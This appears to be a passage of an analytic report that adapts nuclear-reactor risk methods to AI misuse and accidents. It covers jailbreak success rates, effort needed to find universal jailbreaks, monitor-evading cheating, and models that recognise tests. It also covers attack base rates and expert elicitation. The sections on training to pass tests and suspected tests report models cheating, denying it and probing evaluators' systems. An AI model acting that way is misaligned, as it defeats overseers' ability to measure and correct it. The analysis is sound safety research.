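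min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

The defender chooses visible defenses d, the attacker sees them and chooses attack a, and the defender then limits the damage with response m. Suppose the attacker in the two-target example can see the defenses and wants to kill as many people as possible. If the defender concentrates on B, the attacker chooses A, and expected deaths are 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 300,000. If the defender divides the budget, the attacker chooses B, and expected deaths are 0.6 × 200,000 = 120,000.

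The committee also suggested a game-theoretic model and red teaming, in which people play the attackers. Brown and his colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School had built more than a hundred prototype defender-attacker models, which partly answers Ezell's complaint about toy examples. But these models assume a capable and well-informed attacker, and the committee itself called the approach very conservative. The models also don't estimate how often attacks will happen. The committee recommended removing attack frequency from the event tree, so an analyst who wants the yearly frequency of AI-enabled attacks has to find it elsewhere.

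Analysts of cyberattacks commonly use Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a framework that combines the frequency of attacks, vulnerability and the size of the loss. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that such frameworks assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics. These frameworks do not account for AI systems that attack on their own, or for rapid improvements in AI that make a known weakness easier to exploit.

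### A thousand attempts

An attacker can also choose how many times to try. A reactor's emergency pumps may go years without a real demand, but one person can send an AI model hundreds of requests in a day. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is

1 − 0.999^n

| Attempts | Chance that the attacker succeeds at least once |
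|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

To keep the attacker's chance of success over 1,000 attempts to 1%, the safeguard could fail only about once in 100,000 attempts. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 0.3% of messages succeeded against the most resistant model. If the attempts had been independent, someone who sent that model 1,000 messages would have had a 95% chance of at least one success.

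Real attempts are neither independent nor identical. A failure rate of one in 1,000 could mean that every method of attack has a one in 1,000 chance of working on each try. An attacker who repeated one method 1,000 times would then have a 63% chance of succeeding. The same rate could also mean that one method in 1,000 always works and the others never do. An attacker who picked one method at random and repeated it would then have only a 0.1% chance, and would do much better to try a new method each time.

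Attackers also learn from failure. If an attacker's chance of success starts at one in 1,000 and rises by a relative 1% after each failed attempt, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding within about 210 attempts, compared with 690 without learning. But a developer who notices the attempts may block the account or strengthen the filter, which makes later attempts less likely to work.

The DHS assessment also miscounted repeated attacks. If attacks continue until one fails, and each further attack succeeds with probability λ, the expected number of successful attacks, counting an initial success, is 1/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.9 this is ten, but the National Research Council committee found that the DHS formula gave 1.25 and a revised version gave 91. The committee considered even the correct formula unrealistic, because attackers do not have endless equally good opportunities and any detected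 attack would change nearly all the probabilities.

A method that defeats an AI safeguard can spread to other people and may work on every copy of the model, whereas a pump failure at one plant does not make pumps elsewhere more likely to fail. Suppose a safeguard normally fails in 0.1% of attempts, and someone publishes a method that works half the time. If one attempt in 100 uses the new method, the overall failure rate rises to 0.6%. If half of all attempts use it, the rate rises to 25%. The average failure rate over a year therefore depends on how fast methods spread and how fast developers respond, and tests before release do not measure either of these.

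### Measuring effort

Some testers report how much work it takes to defeat a safeguard, rather than what percentage of attempts succeed. Makers of safes have long done something similar. A safe with the American TL-30 rating has to resist skilled testers with common tools for 30 minutes.

UK AISI has specialists look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. According to a British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. By the time the report came out in December 2025, UK AISI had studied more than 30 leading systems over two years. Every system it tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, and protection varied between companies.

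Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version of the company's filters, and none found a universal jailbreak. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a later version. In about 3,700 hours of attempts, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak.

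Hours of attack can measure exposure, as hours of running do for a pump. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a success put the upper bound on the success rate at one per 1,000 hours, for attackers of the same skill. A single success gives only a rough estimate. If a team defeats a safeguard once, after seven hours, and its chance of success is the same in every hour, the Jeffreys prior gives a 90% range of about 1.8 to 40 hours for the average time to a success.

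To turn such a figure into a failure probability, an analyst also needs to know how long attackers will persist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer improves a safeguard so that defeating it takes 400 minutes of work instead of 10. If the time attackers are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with an average of one hour, the share who persist long enough falls from 85% to 0.1%. If the average is 40 hours, the share falls only from 99.6% to 85%. The improvement therefore stops nearly all casual attackers but few determined ones. These times also measure the work of discovering a method, and an attacker who copies a published method can skip most of that work.

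### Training to pass the test

Choosing the version of a model with the best test results can make its measured failure rate too low. Suppose a developer has 100 versions that each fail on 5% of tasks, tests every version on 100 tasks, and keeps the best. There is a 98% chance that the winner's measured failure rate is 1% or less, although its true rate is still 5%. The developer can correct the error by testing the winner on new tasks, but only if the new result isn't used to choose again.

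Training against a test can be harder to correct for. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs and an automated monitor catches 80% of the cheating, so the measured rate is 8%. The developer then trains the model until the monitor finds nothing. If the training removed only the kinds of cheating that the monitor could detect, the model still cheats in 2% of runs, and the unchanged monitor catches none of it. An analyst who corrects the new measurement using the old 80% detection rate would still estimate a cheating rate of zero. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, usually stated as saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

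Asking models whether they cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) checked five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. Models can also interfere with the test itself. AISI describes a task that it had accidentally made impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it attempted to get into AISI's testing systems from outside and set off a security alert.

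### When a model suspects a test

A test is also less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

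This finding does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, and it may have the same suspicion during ordinary work. But the effect on measured failure rates could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, its measured rate is 0.2%. If it almost never suspects one in real use, its actual rate is close to 5%, about 25 times the measured rate.

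An analyst could look separately at the runs in which the model showed no suspicion, but a test of 1,000 runs would contain only about 40 of them. If the model behaved well in all 40, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 7.5% on its failure rate, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 runs were usable. Sorting the runs also depends largely on the model's written reasoning. The AI Security Institute finds that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when told to.

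Developers can make tests more realistic or check samples of real use. Checking real use is probably the better remedy for common failures, but the evidence arrives only after release, which is a drawback when a failure could cause a disaster.

### Valves, crash tests and exhaust

Whether a valve opens depends on physical conditions such as pressure and corrosion, so it behaves the same way in a test as in operation if the test reproduces those conditions. But people can still make the result misleading, for example by lubricating a valve just before its scheduled test, which can hide that it would have stuck. The NRC warned plants about this practice, called preconditioning, in 1997.

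In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, introduced a crash test of the front corner on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened their cars to pass it. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had its top rating for the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn that rating on the passenger side too. The driver's side was safer, but its rating had become poor evidence about the safety of the rest of the car.

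Volkswagen's diesel cars are the nearest parallel to an AI model that detects when it is being tested. Their software detected the laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, some emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the American limit. Researchers found the difference by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving, and the company admitted the deception in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers had written the code on purpose, so investigators could look for it in the software. An AI model can learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and its developers cannot yet reliably find such a tendency by inspecting the weights.

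## How often accidents and attacks begin

A safeguard's failure rate is a probability per attempt. To convert it into accidents per year, an analyst also needs the number of attempts per year, just as Rasmussen's team needed the frequency of pipe breaks. American reactor analysts now estimate most initiating-event frequencies by counting past events, and rely on expert judgment for a few events that have never happened.

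### Frequencies for reactors

Ma and colleagues give frequencies for 49 kinds of initiating event. They measure exposure in reactor critical years, which include only time when a reactor is running. The table shows six events, ranging from common to never seen.

| Initiating event | Events | Reactor critical years | Period | Mean frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient (pressurized water reactor) | 300 | 597 | 2011–2020 | 0.52 |
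| Loss of offsite power | 35 | 1,389 | 2006–2020 | 0.025 |
| Burst steam generator tube | 3 | 1,962 | 1988–2020 | 0.0018 |
| Loss of safety-related cooling water (open system) | 1 | 2,952 | 1988–2020 | 0.0005 |
| Large loss of coolant (pressurized water reactor) | 0 | 1,097 | 2003–2020 | 0.000006 |
| Rupture of the reactor vessel | no count used | – | – | 0.0000001 |

The analysts choose how many years of data to use for each type of event. In 1975 a plant had about ten transients a year, including a few planned shutdowns, and now it has about one unplanned shutdown every two years. Old data would make today's rate look far too high, which is why plant owners had asked for shorter periods, and ten recent years already supply 300 events. But ten years of data on burst tubes would probably contain only about one event, so the analysts use data going back to 1988 and accept that plants may have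 changed since then.

A reactor loses offsite power, the electricity supplied from outside the plant, about once in 40 years of running. The rate varies widely between plants. For weather-related losses, which made up ten of the 35, the 90% range runs from 0.00013 to 0.024 per year, a factor of about 180. Reactors that were shut down lost offsite power 17 times in 127 years, more than five times the rate for running reactors.

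The average frequency of losing offsite power has been stable for running reactors. *Loss of Offsite Power 2007 Update* (2010) put it at 0.0276 per year and *Loss of Offsite Power 2009 Update* (2011) at 0.0280, compared with 0.025 in the 2020 data. Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2017) found that the frequency had been rising over the previous ten years. Its 2020 edition found no significant trend, but with one more year of data, Ma (2022), in *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Analysis and Trend Summary*, reported a falling one. With only two or three losses a year nationwide, a few storms can reverse a trend. Outages have been getting longer, however, which makes diesel generator failures more likely, because the generators are more likely to fail while running than when starting.

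The published estimate for a large loss of coolant starts from an expert panel's judgment and gives it about as much weight as 50,000 years of operation, so 1,097 years without an event lowered the estimate by only about 2%. With the Jeffreys prior instead, the same record would give 0.00046 per year, almost 80 times the published figure. For a ruptured vessel, Ma and colleagues use a value from WASH-1285, a 1974 report, with a 90% range that spans a factor of more than 40,000.

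### From intent to detected attempts

When someone deliberately misuses an AI system, the initiating event is the attempt. The yearly number of attempts is

attempts = people with intent × share who try that year × attempts per person who tries

and the number that anyone finds out about is

detected cases = attempts × share detected

An analyst has to decide what counts as one attempt. If a person with one plan opens ten accounts and sends 500 requests to an AI model, the analyst can count people, plans, accounts or requests, as long as the safeguard's failure probability is for the same unit. An analyst who counts plans but uses the failure probability for a single request will greatly underestimate the risk, because the attacker had 500 chances.

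Suppose next, again with invented numbers, that an AI company detects 12 cases of attempted misuse in a year. There were 24 attempts if it detects half of them, and 240 if it detects 5%, so the unknown detection share makes the total uncertain by a factor of ten. The small count adds less uncertainty. With the Jeffreys prior, the 90% range for the underlying yearly number of detected cases is about 7 to 19, a factor of less than three. Several more years of counting would narrow that range but would not reduce the uncertainty about the share detected.

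Changes in detection can also look like changes in behavior. If attempts stay at 240 but the company improves its monitoring from catching 5% of them to catching 10%, its reported cases double.

Comparing two sources sometimes helps to estimate the total number of attempts. Suppose the police detect ten attempts, five of which are also among the company's 12. The company found half of the police's cases, so if the two detect cases independently, it probably found half of all attempts, which would make the total 24. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. But the estimate will be too low if careless people are easier for both to catch. If there were 240 attempts, 20 careless and 220 careful, and each source caught half of the careless ones and 1% of the careful ones, each would find about 12 cases, with about five in common. The same calculation would then give a total of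 roughly 30.

### Recent counts of cyberattacks

Japanese companies must report leaks of personal information to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June 2026, then 830 in the first 16 days of October. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven a day in the spring and an average of 3.4 a day in the previous fiscal year. The offsite-power record shows nothing like this eightfold rise within months.

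The rise in attacks may have been smaller than the rise in reports. Reports are counted by date of discovery, so a July break-in that a company noticed in October adds to the October count. One attack on a cloud provider can also produce reports from many of its customers. If 500 of the 830 reports came from ten such attacks, the total would be 340 attacks. *Double Trouble* describes these incidents as increasingly common, and *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports the same problem a month later.

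The reports also count successful attacks, not attempts. Eight times as many breaches could result from eight times as many attempts, or from the same number of attempts against defenses that fail eight times as often. An analyst who used the breach count as the starting frequency in an event tree, then multiplied it by the probability that the defenses fail, would count the defenses twice.

AI's role in the rise is uncertain. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI tools, and News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* mentions the "possible use" of Chinese-developed AI. Another News On Japan article, *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*, suggests that the language used to make Japanese companies difficult targets for foreign hackers. If that is right, the increase in Japan is a poor guide to countries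 that never had this protection.

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Johnson (2026) in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Johnson's account of the announcement gives no count. Earlier assessments were more cautious. Software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates, but Martin (2026) wrote on September 22, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* still reported no matching rise in exploitation.

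These statements can all be true. Victims and investigators may take weeks to recognize an attack. AI-assisted attacks can also increase while the total stays the same, if hackers who would have attacked anyway start using AI. To find out how many attacks AI has added, an analyst would need a count of all attacks as well as the AI-assisted ones.

According to the NCSC, fast, automated attacks generate a lot of "noise" that defenders can track. Defenders may therefore also be noticing a larger share of these attacks. Johnson reports, citing the analyst Eric Loui, that the American security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to AI agents. Other analysts said hackers increasingly build new software for each target, which makes it harder to tell whether two attacks came from the same group, and so harder to count the attackers.

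AI companies instead publish counts of the misuse they detect. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024, but these included scams and influence campaigns as well as hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one group that used Claude against about 30 organizations. An analyst could count this as one campaign or about 30 attempts.

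A company can only detect misuse of its own models. The attackers the NCSC describes often use cheap open models or illegally resold access. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer does not appear in any developer's logs, so the companies' counts could fall while attacks increase.

### Biological and chemical attacks

The records of biological and chemical attacks are much smaller. The Global Terrorism Database, which the University of Maryland compiles from news reports, lists 33 biological attacks from 1970 to 2019, according to *Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022). They killed nine people and injured 806, including 751 who became ill from one attack in Oregon in 1984. The database has no data for 1993, so the 33 attacks cover 49 years, an average of about two every three years.

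Chemical attacks were more common. *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents Collected by the Global Terrorism Database* (Santos, El Zahran and colleagues, 2019) reports 292 from 1970 to 2015, among 156,772 terrorist incidents of all kinds. That is between six and seven a year, but many involved tear gas or corrosive liquids. The attacks killed an average of seven people each, but the median was zero, so a few attacks account for most of the deaths.

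Neither figure measures how often people attempt mass killing. The 33 biological attacks in the database killed nine people in total, so none killed ten or more. Given 49 years without an attack that deadly, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the frequency of such attacks at about 6% per year, under the conditions of those years.

Even the count of attacks is incomplete. The database lists one biological attack in Japan, but *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) describes several by the religious group of that name, which also released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The biological attacks caused no known deaths, and the authorities learned of most of them only after they began arresting the group's members. Some took place in 1993, the year missing from the database.

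*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (2001) by W. Seth Carus has a broader list, which includes people who never carried out an attack. Of its 180 confirmed cases from the twentieth century, 134 were only threats or hoaxes. In 13 cases someone showed interest in a biological agent without obtaining one, in 12 they obtained one without using it, and in 21 they used it. Terrorists were responsible for five of the 21 and ordinary criminals for the other 16.

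The table compares the main sources.

| Source | What it counts | What it misses | Missing denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese breach reports | Leaks that companies discovered | Failed attacks, and attacks that exposed no personal data | Number of attempts |
| AI companies' threat reports | Misuse that a company stopped and chose to publish | Accounts it did not identify | Share of misuse it detects |
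| Global Terrorism Database | Attacks carried out or attempted | Plots that ended earlier, and attacks without news coverage | Number of people with intent |
| Carus's list | Use, possession, interest and threats | People who gave up without attracting attention | Number of people with intent |

### Do old base rates still apply?

AI could raise these frequencies by reducing the skill an attack requires. The opposing view is that attacks are rare mainly because few people want to commit them. Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation argued in *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975) that terrorists want a large audience rather than many deaths. Mass killing can drive away a group's supporters and provoke governments into destroying it. On this view, making attacks easier would not make them much more common. Jenkins later accepted that many newer groups wanted both an audience and a high death toll,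 so intent can change even without new technology.

The past frequency of attacks is not enough to estimate how often they will begin if AI makes the necessary skills more common. Suppose eight people in the world are both willing and able to carry out a certain attack. They might be eight of 8,000 willing people, or eight of ten. The record before AI would look the same in either case, but if AI made the skill ten times as common among the willing, the number of capable attackers would rise to 80 in the first case and could rise no higher than ten in the second.

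If attacks are rare because few people intend them, fewer people should have tried and failed, or looked for materials and given up, than if attacks are rare because they are difficult. Carus found 25 cases in which someone had shown interest in a biological agent or obtained one without using it, only slightly more than the 21 cases of use. This is modest evidence that intent is scarce. But people who decide at the outset that the task is too hard may leave no evidence, and AI would be most likely to help these people.

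Many people want to carry out cyberattacks, because a thief can profit from them without hurting anyone physically. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The number of attacks can therefore grow even if the number of people who want to attack does not.

The recent rise could come from existing hackers attacking more often or from new, less skilled ones. The NCSC has emphasized speed and cost. Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency said AI tools give a typical attacker no new capability. Johnson describes a case that suggests attacks now take less skill as well. A hacker asked an AI agent to find a way into a healthcare organization in Argentina, without telling it how, and within 90 minutes the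 agent had found and exploited a flaw. The hacker may have been an expert saving time, so although the case shows what a beginner might now manage, it doesn't show how many beginners are trying.

New counts can reveal a large change in the attack rate sooner than a small one. At the old average of about 0.67 biological attacks a year, the chance of three or more in one year is 3%. If the rate rose tenfold, that chance would be 96%, so a single year would probably be enough to notice. If the rate only doubled, the expected number over five years would rise from about three to about seven. A count of five would be almost equally likely at the old rate (12%) and the doubled rate (14%).

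## Expert judgment in place of missing data

When reactor analysts lack data, they use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists and combining them. For example, they cannot learn from pump tests and failure records what a molten core would do to concrete. Analysts of AI accidents lack data on more questions, including how many people would attempt an attack and how much an AI model would help them.

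### Seven panels for five reactors

In the 1980s the NRC repeated the work of the Reactor Safety Study for five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom. It published the results as *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), in draft in 1987 and in final form in 1990 and 1991. By then the records for pumps and valves were fairly good, so most of the questions for experts were about what happens after the core starts to melt. According to the NRC, one panel considered six issues inside the reactor vessel, including whether the heat would burst a coolant pipe before the core melted through the vessel. A burst pipe would relieve the pressure and make a violent failure of the vessel less likely.

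The draft drew 55 letters, totaling about 800 pages, and reports from three review committees. Critics called this first elicitation unrigorous and wanted experts to stay within their own fields. Some also wanted the NRC to drop any variable with little or no data instead of asking experts to guess. The NRC replied that issues often add so much uncertainty because data on them are scarce. That seems right, because an analyst who drops an uncertain variable is in effect assuming a value for it.

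The NRC started again with seven panels from industry, universities and national laboratories. The new procedure had five steps:

1. Trainers taught the experts to express their beliefs as probabilities.
2. Specialists presented the technical evidence, and the panel discussed it.
3. The experts took several weeks to read, consult others and run their own calculations.
4. Each expert gave probability distributions, with written reasons, in a private session with a trained interviewer.
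5. Analysts averaged the distributions, giving every expert the same weight.

*Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees* (Taylor, 1990) reports the findings of a committee chaired by Herbert Kouts, whose members included Rasmussen and Apostolakis. The committee preferred the new procedure for collecting expert judgment to the undocumented guesses of individual analysts, but ranked it below experiments and well-tested calculations. It thought the panels had too many analysts and too few people with practical engineering experience. Many experts had to supply several thousand numbers each.

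The committee also found that some averages hid disagreement among the experts. At Peach Bottom, about 90% of the calculated deaths came from accidents in which molten fuel penetrates the steel containment shell. Some experts thought this would almost always happen in a core melt, and the others thought it hardly ever would. If three experts say 95% and three say 5%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes, and replacing one optimist with a pessimist raises it to 65%. The committee concluded that the actual result depended critically on who sat on the panel.

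The experts' combined distribution for coolant pump seal failure had two narrow peaks far apart, which made the committee uneasy because an experiment could have settled the question. Experiments can also show that expert predictions are wrong. In 1987 Sandia tested a scale model of a concrete containment building under rising pressure, after organizations from several countries had predicted where and at what pressure it would fail. According to the NRC, only one prediction was close.

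### Twelve experts on broken pipes

The NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) describes how a panel of 12 specialists estimated the frequency of pipe breaks. People are poor at judging very small probabilities directly, so some of the panelists first calculated frequencies for a few well-defined cases. Each panelist then estimated how many times more or less likely other breaks were than these. They gave a middle value for each ratio and two bounds, with a 5% chance that the truth lay beyond each bound. After day-long individual interviews, the panel met again, and members could revise their answers.

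Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and these panelists did so on practice questions about almanac facts. The NRC therefore widened the narrowest ranges, which raised the mean frequencies by no more than about a factor of two. Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, doubted the widening was necessary, because people who are overconfident about almanac facts may be less overconfident about their own subject.

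The panelists largely agreed about what makes pipes break, but their estimates differed so much that some confidence intervals around the group estimates spanned a factor of about 1,000. This spread made the method of averaging the most important choice in the analysis. The NRC used the geometric mean, but arithmetic means of the same answers were up to 100 times higher for boiling water reactors and about 30 times higher for pressurized water reactors. The NRC declined to recommend one set of figures for every use.

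To see why the averages differ, suppose one expert estimates the frequency of a break at 10^-3 per reactor-year and another estimates it at 10^-7.

- Arithmetic mean: (10^-3 + 10^-7) / 2 = 5 × 10^-4, or once in 2,000 years
- Geometric mean: √(10^-3 × 10^-7) = 10^-5, or once in 100,000 years

If the second expert lowers the estimate to 10^-9, the arithmetic mean hardly moves, while the geometric mean falls to 10^-6.

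The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them is right and the analyst cannot tell which, the arithmetic mean gives the expected frequency. Over 1,000 reactor-years, the first expert predicts one break and the second predicts 0.0001, so the analyst should expect about half a break. If both experts are making noisy estimates of the same quantity, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is a sensible estimate.

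Brothers defended the geometric mean by arguing that one outlier should not determine the group's answer. In his example, five experts give figures near one in a million and a sixth gives one in 10,000. The arithmetic mean is 1.75 × 10^-5, almost entirely because of the sixth expert, and the geometric mean is 2.25 × 10^-6. But the sixth expert may know of a kind of corrosion that the others have overlooked. For calculating expected harm, the arithmetic mean seems the safer default unless the analyst has a specific reason to discount the outlier.

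For the smallest breaks, the NRC could compare the panel's estimates with experience. The panel's mean for boiling water reactors was 6.5 × 10^-4 per year, close to the observed 5.5 × 10^-4. For pressurized water reactors it was 7.3 × 10^-3, twice the observed rate. The comparison only weakly supports the estimates for large breaks, because many panelists had started from the operating record for small ones.

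### Delphi, equal weights and Cooke's model

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, relies on experts to bring their estimates closer together. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, the experts revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to dominate. In an early trial, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether the final answers were closer to the truth. SaferAI, a research organization, has used a Delphi study in its AI risk models.

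Equal-weight pooling preserves disagreement between experts. For each possible value, the analyst averages the experts' probabilities that the true value is lower, and these averages form one combined distribution. If two experts give narrow ranges that do not overlap, the combined distribution covers both. Averaging the ends of their ranges instead would give a narrow range in between, where neither expert expects the true value to be.

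Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) that experts should earn their weights. His "classical model" works as follows:

1. The experts answer perhaps ten questions from their own field to which the analyst knows, or will soon know, the answers. For each, they give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.
2. The analyst counts how many true values fall into each of the four intervals between and beyond those figures. A well-calibrated expert should have about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
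3. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match those shares at least as badly by chance.
4. The information score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges.
5. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and is zero if calibration falls below a cutoff.
6. The analyst averages the experts' distributions for the real questions using these weights.

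For N questions, with observed shares sᵢ and expected shares pᵢ, the calibration score comes from comparing

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table applies this to three invented experts who each answer ten questions.

| Expert | Below 5th percentile | 5th to median | Median to 95th | Above 95th percentile | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
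| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.31 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert C's ranges missed six of the ten answers. Even if C's information score is twice that of the others, C gets about 0.3% of the total weight, while A gets 72% and B gets 27%. The model is effective at limiting the influence of overconfident experts. But A and B differ on only one answer, so luck can easily determine which of two competent experts gets more weight.

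### Does weighting by performance help?

Testing performance weights on the same questions used to set them favors the classical model. Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when tested this way. They then set the weights with 80% of the questions in each study and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be about one in 1,000.

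That is evidence of an advantage, but the score used to compare the forecasts multiplied calibration by information. On new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts had about twice the information score of the equal-weight forecasts but only about 75% of their calibration score. They won mainly by being more precise, which is a doubtful benefit if the greatest danger is a range that is too narrow.

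Robert Clemen had found no clear advantage for Cooke's model in an earlier test, which held back one question at a time. Cooke objected that the test was unfair to the model, because leaving out a question raises the weight of whichever expert did worst on it. A more basic limitation of all these tests is that they measure how well experts do on questions with available answers, while analysts use elicitation mainly for questions without them.

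### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

Good questions for testing experts' calibration on severe AI accidents are scarce. Experts can be tested on their forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, but someone who forecasts these well may know little about growing a pathogen. A microbiologist may know which steps are hard without knowing how much a current model helps with them. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on 22 participants from AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance, list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from specialists among the obstacles to AI risk models. The number of probabilities experts must estimate also grows quickly with the number of conditions an attack step depends on. A step with four yes-or-no conditions may require 16.

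The Forecasting Research Institute asks forecasters directly for the final probability of a catastrophe. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports estimates from its panel of AI experts and from its new Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which uses AI models as forecasters. AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and an AI catastrophe as one in which AI is the proximate cause. The institute describes the human panel's questions as similar.

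| Outcome | Human experts, May–June 2026 | AI models, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| Any catastrophe by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Any catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

If no AI catastrophe happens by 2050, that will be only weak evidence for choosing between these columns. The outcome has a probability of 98% under the experts' estimates and 94% under the models, so it would favor the experts by a factor of only 1.04.

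The choice of panel affects the estimate, as it did at Peach Bottom. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports on an earlier tournament by the same institute, in which the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record on short-range questions, gave about 2%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap.

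Weighting forecasts by past performance might favor the superforecasters, but their good record in politics and economics may not carry over to AI. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with 8.6% from the experts, and AI systems achieved it in July 2025. This one question cannot settle which group is right about catastrophes.

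### AI models as forecasters

AIRO takes the median forecast of four leading models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The institute can repeat the questions as often as it likes, without the fatigue that the human panelists for NUREG-1150 must have felt. It also asks each model to assume faster AI progress, with capabilities in March 2027 at the 75th percentile of that model's own forecast. Under this assumption, the risk estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

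How researchers ask for a probability affects the answer. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues compared two ways to measure a language model's confidence in its answers to factual questions. One used the probability the model internally assigned to its answer, and the other asked the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. For models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was usually better calibrated, often cutting the calibration error by about half.

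Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), had 12 models estimate the probability of 31 real-world events. The models' combined accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 human forecasters, but the models leaned toward "yes", giving average probabilities above 50% although only about half the events happened. Those models were much weaker than today's. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. That is a good reason to take AI forecasts of ordinary events seriously, but the benchmark can't test forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened.

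Some checks on forecasts can be done without knowing the outcomes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models' probabilities followed simple rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. More consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately. An analyst could apply such checks to AIRO, although a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

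Asking AI models about AI risk is also partly circular, because the models learn from what people have written, including published estimates of that risk. Their agreement with experts is therefore not independent confirmation. Schoenegger's team found that two models became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

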